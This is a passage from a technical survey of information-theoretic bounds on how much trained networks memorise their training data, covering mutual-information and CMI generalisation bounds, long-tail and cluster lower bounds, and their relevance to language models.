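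*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) relaxes this assumption. It estimates the Fisher information of a whole weight matrix from two smaller matrices, one describing the activations that enter it and the other the gradients at its output. This estimate captures correlations between weights in the same matrix and requires little enough computation to be used on large models.

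The same paper undermines another assumption, that flat directions contain little information. It finds that the components of the weights with the lowest curvature are the most likely to be involved in reproducing memorised training data word for word. This is probably because the curvature is averaged over many texts, while a component used for one memorised passage hardly affects the loss on the others. An estimate based on average curvature would assign that component a lot of noise and very few bits, even though someone trying to extract the passage would need it.

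*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) finds a similar pattern in the first layer of an image classifier but not in the last. The network was trained on CIFAR-10 together with images of Gaussian noise, which it had to memorise. When the researchers kept only about 45 of the leading Fisher directions in the first layer, accuracy on real photographs was close to its maximum, but the network classified fewer than 30% of the noise images correctly. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more directions. Curvature can therefore help to locate memorised data, but the same rule won't work for every layer.

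Reordering the units in a hidden layer doesn't change what the network does, but a Gaussian around one set of weights also ignores the equivalent sets. For a layer of 1,000 units, this overstates the information by up to about 8,500 bits, which is negligible beside the 32 million bits in a million 32-bit weights. Bernstein and Yue show that in very wide networks, correcting for this symmetry hardly improves on counting the weights.

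Rescaling matters more. In many networks, multiplying all the weights into a unit by ten and dividing all the weights out of it by ten leaves the output unchanged but alters the curvature for each weight and the distance from a Gaussian prior. Two networks that behave identically therefore get different bit counts. Achille and Soatto avoided this in 2017 by making the noise proportional to the weight, with a log-normal distribution, and using a prior that favours no particular scale. The probabilities in such a prior don't add up to one, which is why their formula has an arbitrary constant.

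The most serious difficulty is that the analyst chooses the noise. Achille and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to choosing a unit of measurement. They care about how the figure changes as β varies, and not much about its absolute value. But the absolute value depends heavily on the choice of noise. In a model with 8 billion weights, making the noise ten times narrower adds about 27 billion bits, or 3.3 gigabytes.

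The average divergence is an upper bound on the information that the noisy weights contain about the training data. People who download a model normally get the exact weights, which may contain much more, because by the data processing inequality adding noise can only remove information about the data. The bound would apply to the released weights only if the developer had added the noise before releasing them.

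Two alternatives avoid Gaussian noise. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* bases its figure for a diffusion model's samples on a small number of separately trained models, so the variation comes from real training runs. This requires extra training and introduces some estimation error. Guo and Li point to work that rounds and compresses a language model's weights. If the compressed model performs as well on its training data as the original, its smaller file size gives a tighter limit without assuming the shape of any distribution. The limit applies only to the compressed model, and it can still be loose because randomness left over from training doesn't compress.

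## 2016–2020: bounds on generalisation from mutual information

A network that does much better on its training examples than on new ones must have weights that depend on the training examples. From 2015 on, researchers formalised this observation as inequalities relating the generalisation gap to the mutual information I(W; D). The inequalities do not require Gaussian noise around the weights, and they provide information about memorisation even when nobody can calculate I(W; D).

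### The bound

The first such bound came from statistics. In *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, Russo and Zou (2015) imagine an analyst who has data on 1,000 people and reports whichever of 2,000 genes correlates best with weight change. The correlation will usually be smaller in a new sample, because chance helped make it the largest in this one. Russo and Zou proved that the average exaggeration is at most σ√(2I), where σ measures the noise in each estimate and I is the mutual information between the analyst's choice and the estimates. If the estimates were 2,000 independent draws of Gaussian noise, I would be ln 2,000, or 7.6 nats, and the bound would be 3.9σ. This is fairly close to the actual average for the largest of 2,000 such draws, which is about 3.4σ.

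Training also selects something because it looks good on the data, with weights in place of genes. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extended the result to this case. Suppose the dataset D consists of n records drawn independently from a distribution P, and training turns them into weights W. Then

|expected gap| ≤ √(2σ² I(W; D) / n).

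The expected gap is the loss on new data minus the loss on the training records, averaged over datasets drawn from P and over training runs. I(W; D) is in nats. σ limits how much the loss of any fixed weights varies from one record to the next. The average of e^(t(loss − mean loss)) must be at most e^(t²σ²/2) for every number t, so the loss has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Any loss that stays between a and b meets this condition with σ = (b − a)/2.

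The data distribution P is fixed, so I(W; D) excludes any information the weights contain about P. The mutual information in the bound is therefore the excess memorisation.

For a classifier that scores 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, σ is 0.5. With 10,000 training records and 100 nats of information (144 bits), the bound is √(2 × 0.25 × 100 / 10,000) = 0.071, so the error rate on new data is on average at most 7.1 percentage points above the error rate on the training data. With 100,000 nats, the bound is 2.24, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. For this loss, the bound reaches 1 at 2 nats, or about 2.9 bits, per training record.

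The bound can also be far too high even when it isn't vacuous. Xu and Raginsky looked for a training algorithm that would keep both the training loss and the mutual information low. They replaced the mutual information with a divergence from a prior and arrived at the Gibbs algorithm, which draws the weights at random and favours those with a low training loss. A parameter b sets how strongly it favours them, and the weights then hold at most 2b nats of information about the data. For b = 100 and 10,000 records, the bound on the generalisation gap is 0.1, while a more direct analysis of the same algorithm gives 0.005.

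### The proof

The proof compares real pairs of dataset and weights with mismatched ones. Let G(D, W) be the loss of the weights W on new data minus their average loss on the dataset D. In a real pair, W came from training on D, so the average of G is the expected generalisation gap. A mismatched pair combines W from one training run with D from another. D is then new data for W, so G is zero on average. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the distribution of real pairs from that of mismatched pairs is I(W; D).

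The Donsker–Varadhan inequality holds for any function F of the pair:

I(W; D) ≥ E_real[F] − ln E_mismatched[e^F],

where E is an average over pairs of the kind named. If F tends to be larger for real pairs than for mismatched ones, the two kinds of pair must differ, and the inequality converts the difference into a minimum number of nats.

Now let F be λG for some positive number λ. The first term is then λ times the gap. In the second, G is an average over n independent records, which divides the σ² in the condition on the loss by n. The condition therefore gives ln E_mismatched[e^(λG)] ≤ λ²σ²/(2n), and so

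I(W; D) ≥ λ · gap − λ²σ²/(2n).

This is true for every λ, and the right-hand side is largest at λ = n · gap/σ². Substituting that value gives

I(W; D) ≥ n · gap² / (2σ²),

which rearranges to the bound. (If the gap is negative, the same steps work with a negative λ.)

### Single training runs

The expected gap is an average, so it can be small even if the gap is large in some training runs. *Learners that Use Little Information* (Bassily, Moran and colleagues, 2017) bounds the probability of a large gap. If the weights hold at most d bits of information about n training records, the error rates on new and training data differ by more than ε with probability below (d + 1)/(2nε² − 1). With 144 bits and 10,000 records, the probability of a difference of more than 20 percentage points is at most about 18%.

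That guarantee is weak, but Bassily and colleagues showed that mutual information can't give a much stronger one. They constructed a learner whose output contains only a few bits of information about its n training records, however large n is. With probability at least 1/n, it makes no errors on those records and is wrong on at least half of new ones. Most of the time it gives the same harmless answer, which keeps the average information low.

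### The sample average

The bound is useless even for a learner that only averages its data. Suppose each record is a number drawn from a Gaussian distribution with variance v. The learner's only weight is the average of the n records, and its loss is the squared difference between the weight and a record. The expected loss is v + v/n on new data but v − v/n on the training records, because the weight lies closer to the numbers used to compute it. The gap is therefore 2v/n, which becomes negligible as n grows. But the weight is an exact, noiseless function of continuous data, so I(W; D) is infinite, and so is any bound based on it.

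Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, looked at one record at a time. To someone who has seen none of the records, the weight has a variance of v/n. To someone who has seen record Z_i, it has a variance of (n − 1)v/n², which comes from the other n − 1 records. For Gaussian quantities, the mutual information is half the logarithm of the ratio of these variances:

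I(W; Z_i) = ½ ln(n/(n − 1)).

For 100 records, this is 0.005 nats each, which adds up to about half a nat. The rest of the infinite total appears only when someone combines records. Anyone who knows 99 of the 100 numbers can work out the last one exactly from the average.

Bu and colleagues' bound uses only the information about each record:

|expected gap| ≤ (1/n) Σ √(2σ² I(W; Z_i)).

The bound based on individual records is never worse than Xu and Raginsky's, because for independent records the terms I(W; Z_i) add up to at most I(W; D), and the sum of their square roots is largest, for a given total, when the terms are equal.

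For the sample average, the squared loss has tails too heavy for the usual condition, so Bu and colleagues used a more general form of the bound. With 100 records, the bound is 0.143v and the true gap is 0.02v. With 10,000 records, the bound is 0.0141v and the gap is 0.0002v. The bound is finite, but as the dataset grows it shrinks like 1/√n, while the gap shrinks like 1/n. Wu, Manton and colleagues (2023) discuss this mismatch in *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors* and give new bounds for which, under an extra condition, the mutual information directly determines how fast the bound shrinks.

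The record-by-record version is also easier to estimate. Bu and colleagues tried it on a classifier with two weights and records of two measurements and a label. They trained it 5,000 times on fresh data and estimated the mutual information from how the weights varied with one record. The estimated bound fell with the number of records in much the same way as the true gap. This way of estimating the bound wouldn't work for a large network. According to the estimator's error guarantee, halving the squared error takes about 2^(k/2) times as many training runs, where k is the number of weights plus the number of values in a record. That is about six times as many for this classifier, where k is 5, and more than 2^500 times as many for a network with 1,000 weights.

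Measuring the information that weights hold about each record separately comes closer to showing whose data they hold, but it can miss information about how records relate. For example, if a network stored only whether two fair coin tosses in its dataset matched, its weights would hold one bit about the pair and none about either toss alone.

### Threshold problems

Adding noise to the average would make it less precise and its mutual information finite. But Bassily and colleagues found a problem in which a broad class of learners must reveal information about their training data, even if they use randomness. The task is to learn a cut-off on a line of N points. Points below the cut-off have the label 0, and the rest have the label 1. The learner must output a cut-off that fits all n of its examples.

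For any such learner there is a distribution of examples for which the output reveals at least a constant times

(log log N) / n²

bits about the dataset. For a learner that uses no randomness, the proof starts with datasets that contain the lowest point many times, one other point i with the label 0, and one higher point j with the label 1. The learner's cut-off must lie above i and no higher than j. Bassily and colleagues put the answers for all pairs (i, j) in a table and proved that, if there are 2^k points, some row or column contains at least k/2 different answers. Suppose it is a row, so that i is fixed. They then chose a distribution that usually produces the lowest point, sometimes i, and sometimes one of the values of j that lead to different answers. A dataset of the required form turns up with a probability of the order of 1/n², and when it does, the learner's answer reveals which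 j it saw. With about k/2 possible answers, that is about log k bits, and k is log N.

The practical effect is tiny, since log log N is only 6 for cut-offs among all 64-bit numbers, even before the division by n². But on a continuous line N is infinite, so no limit on the information can hold for all distributions, even though cut-offs are among the easiest things to learn from a few examples. The result covers only learners that output a cut-off and fit every example. Bassily and colleagues left open whether other learners could do better. They also showed that a learner that knows the distribution of the points in advance can learn with an amount of information that doesn't depend on N.

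Low mutual information doesn't guarantee privacy either. In another problem from the same paper, exactly one point has the label 1 and the learner has to find it. A learner that chooses at random among the answers that fit the data reveals at most 2 bits about the data, however many points there are. Under strict differential privacy, a learner that must answer with a single point needs more examples as the number of points grows.

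### Conditional mutual information

Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, attributed the infinities to the fact that a single exact real number contains infinitely many bits. A network that reveals just one record can therefore have infinite mutual information with its dataset, even though one record hardly affects the generalisation gap. They proposed a measure that counts each record as at most one bit.

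Imagine n pairs of records, all drawn from the same distribution. For each pair, a hidden coin toss decides which record goes into the training set, and the network never sees the other. Now show someone all 2n records together with the trained weights. The conditional mutual information, or CMI, is the amount that the weights tell this person about the coins:

CMI = I(W; coins | pairs).

The coins have n bits of entropy in total, so the CMI can't exceed n bits, even if the weights contain the complete dataset. The unused records exist only in the analysis, and training proceeds as usual. For a loss between 0 and 1, Steinke and Zakynthinou proved that

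|expected gap| ≤ √(2 · CMI / n),

with the CMI in nats.

The CMI measures how well someone could identify the training records among other candidates, not how much of their content the weights hold. The two learners described earlier each hold 300 bits about ten random strings, but their CMIs differ. The one that stores three complete strings has a CMI of only 3 bits, because its weights determine three of the ten coin flips and give no information about the others. The one that stores 30 bits of every string has a CMI of almost 10 bits, because 30 bits are nearly always enough to tell a string from its random partner. A telephone number and a novel each count for one bit if the weights make clear that they were in the training set.

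This change removes the difficulty with cut-offs. Steinke and Zakynthinou describe a learner that fits all its examples and has a CMI below a fixed constant, no matter how fine the line is or how many examples there are. They also give a general limit based on the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. A family with VC dimension d has a learner that makes as few training errors as possible and has a CMI of at most d ln n + 2 nats. Cut-offs have a VC dimension of 1, so for 10,000 records the general limit is 11.2 nats, which bounds the gap at 4.7 percentage points. Differential privacy also limits the CMI, even in its weaker "approximate" form, which allows a small probability of failure.

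The sample average is still a problem because its CMI is at the maximum. Each of the 2^100 possible outcomes of 100 coin flips almost certainly gives a different average, so the exact average identifies all 100 flips. Yet the average reveals almost nothing about any one record, and finding the right combination of flips could require searching through a vast number of them.

### From the gap to memorisation

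These inequalities guarantee a small gap when the weights hold few bits about the training data, but the gap can also be small when they hold many. For example, if a copy of the training set is appended to the file of a network that predicts well, in places that don't affect its predictions, the weights hold every bit of the data but the gap doesn't change. Steinke and Zakynthinou similarly note that a badly designed learner with several equally good answers to choose from could encode its training data in the choice. A large value of the bound isn't evidence of memorisation either. When the only weight is the sample average, the bound is infinite, even though that number reveals almost nothing about any one record.

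A large gap is evidence of memorisation because the same inequality gives a minimum for the information. A network that has learned to reproduce 10,000 coin-toss labels perfectly has an error rate of 0 on the training data and 50% on new data. With σ = 0.5, its weights must therefore hold at least 10,000 × 0.5² / (2 × 0.5²) = 5,000 nats, or about 7,200 bits, about the dataset. This minimum is fairly close to the 10,000 bits in the labels. Strictly, it applies to the average gap over many datasets, but with coin-toss labels the gap is nearly the same for every dataset.

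A small gap between training error and test error is weak evidence that a network has not memorised individual records. If a network completely memorises 100 records out of a million and performs on the rest as it would on new data, its error rate on the training set is at most 0.01 percentage points lower than on new data. That difference would be hard to detect, and its small size would not protect the 100 people in those records.

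*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small generalisation gap requires only that the network's losses reveal little about which records it trained on, even though the weights as a whole may reveal much more. The paper divides the information in the weights into general rules, individual facts that don't follow from the rules, and excess memorisation of which examples were in the dataset. A network may need a lot of information about individual facts to be accurate. Xu and colleagues consider a model that must pick out a few true claims from a very large number of equally plausible false ones, using scores that carry on average R nats of information per true claim. If the model accepts all the true claims, it must also accept at least a fraction e^(−R) of the false ones, which is about 5% at 3 nats per claim.

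### Newer bounds and large models

More recent bounds are tighter because they depend on a smaller amount of information. *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (Lu, Frey and colleagues, 2026) places many earlier bounds in a single framework that treats the training set as a random choice of n records from n + m candidates. With m = 1, the unknown is which single record was left out of training. As m tends to infinity, the framework connects to the bounds based on ordinary mutual information.

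They also describe a sequence of bounds that replace the weights with something simpler: first the network's predictions for the candidates, then its losses on them, then the difference between the two losses in each pair, and finally a yes-or-no version of the losses. By the data processing inequality, each step cannot increase the information, so each bound is at least as tight as the one before. The last bound, from earlier work, gives the gap exactly. But it is less useful for studying memorisation than the looser bound based on the weights, because it can't detect information in the weights that doesn't affect the losses.

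Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, compress the weights by projecting them onto a small number of random directions and rounding the result. They then bound the generalisation gap using the information that remains plus the change in the gap caused by compression. This gives bounds of the order of 1/√n on some specially constructed problems where ordinary CMI bounds are uninformative. They also prove that for every learner that memorises, there is another that doesn't and has a comparable gap. A comparable gap doesn't by itself mean comparable accuracy, since a network that ignores its data has no gap.

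For single training runs, Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure*, apply the data processing inequality to the event that the generalisation gap exceeds a given threshold. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which corresponds to mutual information, their method only matches the best earlier result, but it does better with several other measures of dependence.

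Maximal leakage, one of the measures they discuss, can be large even when the weights reveal much of the data only in rare runs. It is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing the weights can improve someone's chance of guessing any fact about the dataset. The erratic learner that copies all 1,000 bits of its data in one run out of a thousand has a mutual information of only one bit. Its maximal leakage is about 990 bits, because seeing the weights raises the chance of guessing the whole dataset from 2^(−1,000) to about one in a thousand.

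Getting a useful number from these bounds for a large model requires estimating the information in its weights. Lu and colleagues say that estimating this for high-dimensional weights is too difficult for such bounds to be practical. They demonstrate their own bounds on simple examples, such as averaging coin tosses.

The mutual information can't exceed the size of the weights file, which gives an upper limit without any estimation. For the model with 8 billion 32-bit parameters, that limit is 177 billion nats. Its 15 trillion training tokens make up 15 billion documents if documents average 1,000 tokens. If the loss is the share of a document's tokens that the model fails to predict, Xu and Raginsky's bound is 2.4, which is useless because the loss can't exceed 1. If the weights held only 4 bits per parameter about the data, the bound would be 0.86, which is hardly better.

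Counting each token as a separate record would reduce the bound for the full file size to 0.077, but the theorem requires independent records, and the tokens in a document depend heavily on one another. Even that bound would allow a great deal of memorisation. If the model normally gets half of all tokens wrong, it could predict 15% of its training text perfectly and stay within the bound. That would be more than 2 trillion tokens, far more text than a 32-gigabyte file could hold.

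## 2020–2025: when accurate learning requires retaining irrelevant data

Low mutual information guarantees a small generalisation gap, but an accurate network may need a lot of information about its training data. The cut-off problem of Bassily and colleagues required learners to reveal only a tiny amount. Around 2020, theorists began to describe problems in which every accurate learner must retain a large share of its training data, including details irrelevant to the task.

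### Rare examples

Photographs of birds include common views of common species, but also many unusual combinations of species, angle and background. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, modelled such data as a mixture of subpopulations, a few frequent and very many rare. In a dataset drawn from such a "long-tailed" mixture, many subpopulations are represented by only one example, called a singleton.

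If a network can't work out a singleton's label from the rest of the dataset, it can label that subpopulation correctly only by remembering the one example. Remembering it lowers the error rate by about 1/n if the subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all data, but by almost nothing if the subpopulation is a thousand times rarer. In either case the learner sees only one example, so it can't tell the two cases apart and has to remember the example in both.

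Feldman calculated what each mislabelled singleton costs. Let α be the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. A subpopulation that appeared exactly once among n examples has an average frequency of

v = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹],

where E is the average over subpopulations. For each singleton that a learner mislabels, its error rate rises by at least v above the best possible rate. This assumes that a network that gets the singleton right also tends to get new members of the subpopulation right. Feldman shows that some linear classifiers behave in this way and expects the same of deep networks.

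For example, if 50,000 examples are drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i), about 17% of the examples are singletons and v is 0.47/n. A learner that guesses the singletons' labels among ten classes gets 90% of them wrong. This adds 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points, to the best learner's error rate of about 15%.

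By the same reasoning, a network has to memorise even a mislabelled singleton, because the given label is still the best available prediction. In a large subpopulation, it can correct a wrong label using the other examples. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples may also help a network combine rare features in new ways.

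Some of the evidence from real networks comes from differentially private training, which prevents a network from memorising individual labels. In results that Feldman cites, private training reached 98% accuracy on handwritten digits and 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models trained without privacy. However, private training also adds noise, so the lack of memorisation may not account for the whole difference.

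Feldman counts a training example's label as memorised if the network is much more likely to predict it after training on that example than after training without it. With ten classes, a label carries at most 3.3 bits, so Feldman's argument does not establish how much of the photograph itself a network has to retain.

### Strings with a few fixed positions

Brown and colleagues described problems in which a network has to retain much of each example as well as its label. In one, each example is a string of d bits, labelled with the cluster it belongs to. Each cluster has a few fixed positions at which all its strings match, and every other bit is set by a separate coin toss for each string. The clusters are equally common, and the learner gets as many examples as there are clusters, so about 37% of the clusters appear exactly once. The learner then has to name the cluster of a new string.

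The experiments used 500 clusters and strings of 1,000 bits, of which about 170 were fixed. A learner that knew the fixed positions could recognise a cluster by 16 of them. A string from another cluster matches all 16 with probability 2^(−16), so the chance of confusion with any of the other 499 clusters is below 1%. Recording 16 positions and their values takes about 176 bits, all of which describe the cluster rather than the individual example.

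But a learner with only one example can't tell which positions are fixed, because the fixed values look as random as the others. It has to compare whole strings. A new string from the same cluster agrees with the stored one in about 585 positions on average, while an unrelated string agrees in 500, give or take 16, so the difference is easy to detect. If the learner had kept only 100 positions, the averages would be 58.5 and 50, give or take 5, and about 4% of unrelated strings would match as well as a typical string from the right cluster. With about 300 clusters in the training data, the right one would rarely be the best match.

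Brown and colleagues proved that, for large n, every learner with an error rate close enough to the best possible one has

I(W; D | P) ≥ constant × nd.

The dataset contains nd bits, so the weights retain a constant fraction of it. Excess memorisation excludes what the weights encode about the fixed positions, so nearly all of the retained bits are random and irrelevant to the task. The result applies to any kind of model and any training algorithm.

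Their other main problem is a simplified form of language modelling. Each cluster has a hidden reference string of random bits. An example is the beginning of that string, cut off at a random point, with some bits flipped. The learner has to predict the next bit of another such extract. It can't know where the new extract will stop, so it might need any bit of the example. To approach the best possible accuracy, it has to retain nearly all of each singleton, including the flipped bits. If a tenth of the bits are flipped, recording their positions takes about 0.47 bits per position, all of which is excess memorisation.

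In one variant, about half of the data comes from clusters with a frequency near 1/(2n), and the rest comes from clusters so rare that a second example will practically never appear. Forgetting singletons from the very rare clusters would barely reduce accuracy, but the learner can't distinguish them from the useful singletons.

This conflicts with privacy, because unique records from small groups are the most likely to be sensitive. Differential privacy limits how much information the weights can hold about each record, so a private learner can't come close to the best accuracy on these problems when the strings are long.

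More data removes the conflict in the cluster problem. With about log d examples of a cluster, the learner can identify which positions never change and store only a few of them.

Brown and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could recover the strings. They trained logistic regression classifiers and networks with one hidden layer on 500 strings, in 20 independent trials. The attacker knew the label of a singleton and could query the classifier for its probabilities on any string. One attack starts from a random string and sets each position in turn to the value that gives the target label the higher probability. It recovered nearly every bit from logistic regression and 94% from the networks, where guessing would give 50%. Another attack, which takes a majority vote over many random strings, recovered about 98% from the networks but only 67% from logistic regression.

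In one run, a network stored examples before it could use them to classify new strings. After about 750 training steps, the attack could recover nearly 90% of the singletons' bits, but the network still misclassified almost all new strings from singleton clusters.

### Strong data processing inequalities

These results depend on particular kinds of artificial data and count only clusters with a single example. In 2025, Feldman and colleagues developed a more general method. They consider the task of deciding whether a new point belongs to a given cluster or to the background. The learner sees n points from the cluster. Let θ be the cluster's parameters, such as its centre, and X a new point from the same cluster. D is again the training data and W the weights.

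The weights depend on X only through D, so the data processing inequality gives I(W; X) ≤ I(W; D). A *strong* data processing inequality improves this to

I(W; X) ≤ ρ I(W; D),

where ρ is less than 1 and depends on how closely new points resemble the training data. Suppose D is one random bit and X is a bit that agrees with it 55% of the time. Their correlation is 0.1, and ρ is the square of the correlation, 0.01. Weights that store D exactly hold one bit about D but only about 0.007 bits about X.

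Brown and colleagues had already used an inequality of this kind for the clusters of strings. Identifying the correct cluster among k singletons takes about log₂ k bits. If a fraction f of the positions is fixed, each bit that the weights hold about a stored string provides at most f² bits about a new string from its cluster. The new string belongs to only one of the k clusters, so on average only 1/k of the information in the weights is relevant to it. Therefore f² I(W; D)/k must be at least about log₂ k. They set f² to about 2 ln k/d, which makes I(W; D) at least about 0.72kd bits, minus an allowance for errors. The singletons make up 37% of the dataset, so this lower bound is at most about a quarter of all nd bits. Brown and colleagues conjecture that the factor of 0.72 can be raised to nearly 1.

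In the yes-or-no problem, an accurate classifier also needs a minimum amount of information about X. Feldman and colleagues give background points the same distribution as points from a cluster that nobody has seen. Without the weights, nobody could tell a background point from X. As in the proof of the generalisation bound, I(W; X) is therefore the divergence between real pairs, made up of the weights and a new point from their own cluster, and mismatched pairs, in which a background point replaces it. Reducing each pair to the classifier's answer can't increase the divergence. If the classifier accepts two thirds of the cluster's points and one third of background points, the divergence between its answers is

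(2/3) log₂ 2 + (1/3) log₂ (1/2) = 1/3 bit.

The mutual information between the network weights and the training data, I(W; X), must be at least c, which depends on the error rate but not on the number of dimensions. For an error rate of 10%, c is more than 2 bits.

Dividing by ρ gives I(W; D) ≥ c/ρ. If ρ = 0.0001, weights that contain a third of a bit of information about the new point must contain at least 3,300 bits about the training data.

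Some of those bits describe the cluster, which the learner is supposed to learn. A second strong inequality limits their number:

I(W; θ) ≤ τ I(W; D).

The excess is I(W; D) − I(W; θ), and so

excess memorisation ≥ (1 − τ) I(W; D) ≥ c(1 − τ)/ρ.

### Clusters with several examples

Both factors are easy to calculate for Gaussian clusters. Each point has d coordinates, and corresponding coordinates of two points from the same cluster have a correlation of r. The average of the n training points contains everything they reveal about the cluster. Its correlations with a new point and with the cluster's centre give

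ρ = nr² / (1 + (n − 1)r) and τ = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r),

so the excess is at least c(1 − r)/(nr²).

Feldman and colleagues set r to a constant times 1/√d, which is just enough to recognise the cluster from one example. The dot product of two points from the same cluster is about rd, a multiple of √d. For unrelated points, it is around zero, give or take √d. With this r, the minimum excess is of the order of d/n.

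This lower bound holds for every n. When n is below a small multiple of √d, a simple learner matches it to within a logarithmic factor by averaging the training points and keeping about d/n of the coordinates. Averaging more points reduces the noise, so the learner needs fewer coordinates.

For the strings with fixed positions, the minimum is on the order of d/2^(2n) when n is at most a small multiple of log d. It falls much faster because each additional example rules out about half of the remaining free positions, which doubles the share of fixed positions among those left. The number of positions the learner needs is inversely proportional to the square of that share, so each example reduces it by a factor of four.

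With d = 10,000, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the formulas give the following numbers of bits:

| Training points in the cluster | Gaussian cluster | Strings with fixed positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 3,333 | 156 |
| 10 | 1,000 | outside the range |
| 100 | 100 | outside the range |

These are totals for the whole cluster. The 1,000 bits for a cluster of 10 points average 100 bits per point, while a cluster of 100 points averages one bit per point.

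The constants also affect these results. Doubling r divides the Gaussian figures by about four. At 100 points, n equals √d, which may be too large for the simple learner to match the lower limit. For strings, the theorem also subtracts a term of the order of √d log d to account for information about the fixed positions. With d = 10,000, this term is about 1,300 bits, so the theorem guarantees no excess for three examples. The main term, d/64, exceeds the subtracted term only if the strings are longer than about 1.8 million bits.

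When a dataset contains many clusters, the minimum amounts of information that must be retained about each one add up. With 1,000 equally common clusters and 7,000 examples, only about six clusters have a single example, so an argument based on singletons gives a very small lower bound. Feldman and colleagues also treat a binary version of the Gaussian problem, in which each bit agrees with the cluster's centre slightly more often than not. For strings of 10,000 bits, their formula gives roughly 1,000 × 10,000/7, or 1.4 million bits, which is 2% of the dataset. The requirement nearly disappears when each cluster has more than about √d log d examples, or roughly a thousand here, because a majority vote in each position then recovers the centre.

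### Convex problems and a companion that doesn't memorise

Accurate learners can also carry a lot of information about their training data in problems without rare clusters. *Information theoretic lower bounds for information theoretic upper bounds* (Livni, 2023) and *Information complexity of stochastic convex optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) study convex problems, where the loss as a function of the weights has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck.

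In the main example from Attias and colleagues, each record is a vector z of length at most 1. The learner chooses a weight vector w, also of length at most 1, and its loss is minus the inner product of w and z. The best w therefore points in the direction of the data's mean. Getting within ε of the best possible loss takes on the order of 1/ε² records.

According to Sefidgaran and colleagues, Attias and colleagues proved that for every such learner there is a data distribution for which the conditional mutual information (CMI) is also of the order of 1/ε². CMI measures how well the weights identify the training records. Here it is proportional to n, so the standard bound on the generalisation gap, √(8 · CMI/n), doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. If the weights identified every record, the bound would be 2.4 for any n, although the loss can only lie between −1 and 1. Sefidgaran and colleagues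 prove that the gap in this problem is at most 8/√n, or 0.08 for 10,000 records.

Attias and colleagues also construct an attacker who knows the data distribution. With a probability of at least one third, the attacker recognises a number of training records of the order of 1/ε², and the chance of mistaking any new record for a training record can be as small as one likes. But the construction needs a number of weights of the order of n⁴ log n. For 10,000 records that is about 10^17. (A preprint gives n² log n, or about 10^9.)

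In Livni's problem, the loss is the squared distance between w and z, so the learner has to estimate the mean of the data. Even Bu and colleagues' record-by-record bound is uninformative for this problem. Feldman and colleagues point out that this learner has to estimate many independent parameters, whereas the learner in their own problem only has to answer yes or no.

Sefidgaran and colleagues reply with their companion learner, which has a comparable gap but doesn't memorise. In the linear problem, they project the trained weights onto random directions, add noise, and map the result back to the original number of weights. The number of directions is proportional to log n, where n is the number of training records. For 10,000 records, about 4,600 directions keep the average gap within order 1/n of the original.

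The companion's CMI is small compared with n, which severely limits any attacker. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* sharpens this limit. If an attacker has probability q of labelling at least 30% of the training records as training data, then for large n it has probability almost q of also labelling more than 29% of new records as training data.

The companion doesn't contradict Attias and colleagues' theorem, which covers only weight vectors of length at most 1. Mapping the projected weights back produces a much longer vector. For problems of the size that the published theorem requires, its average squared length grows at least like n³, where n is the number of records. With 10,000 records, the vector is on the order of a million times too long.

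Whether the companion is also accurate depends on the loss. In the linear problem, its weights on average equal the original ones, so its average loss on new data is the same. Sefidgaran and colleagues also give a version of their result for the loss on new data. In the linear problem, then, accuracy and the limit on length together force a learner to memorise.

In Livni's problem, the loss includes the squared length of the weights. This term is the same for training records and new ones, so it cancels out of the generalisation gap but still adds to the loss. With a squared length of the order of 10^12, the companion would be a useless estimate of the mean, however small its gap.

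The results for clusters of strings also apply to the companion. Brown and colleagues place no limit on the form or size of the weights, so any companion that retained too little of the strings would be less accurate.

### From Gaussian clusters to language models

Feldman and colleagues argue that their Gaussian result is relevant to language models. A language model predicts the next token from a fixed list, so it is a kind of classifier. It represents each context as an embedding, a list of numbers, and contexts with similar meanings have nearby embeddings. The embeddings therefore form clusters, many of them rare, and the model has to recognise a rare cluster from a few examples to predict well on it. Feldman and colleagues use the Gaussian distribution as a standard model of a cluster, but acknowledge that real clusters may not have a simple form.

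The number of bits this implies depends mainly on r, the correlation between points in the same cluster. The minimum excess, c(1 − r)/(nr²), does not depend on d, the number of dimensions. It becomes d/n only because Feldman and colleagues make r about as small as learning from one example allows. For a single training point, (1 − r)/r² is 9,900 if r is 0.01, 90 if r is 0.1 and 2 if r is 0.5. A good embedding creates clusters by putting similar contexts close together, which should also make r large and so reduce how much a model has to memorise about them. Feldman and colleagues don't measure r in a language model.

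The theorem also takes the embedding as given, whereas a language model learns its embeddings from the same text that it may be memorising. Gaussian coordinates have unlimited precision, but a passage of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 65,536 contains at most 1,600 bits, so no model could need to retain 10,000 bits about it.

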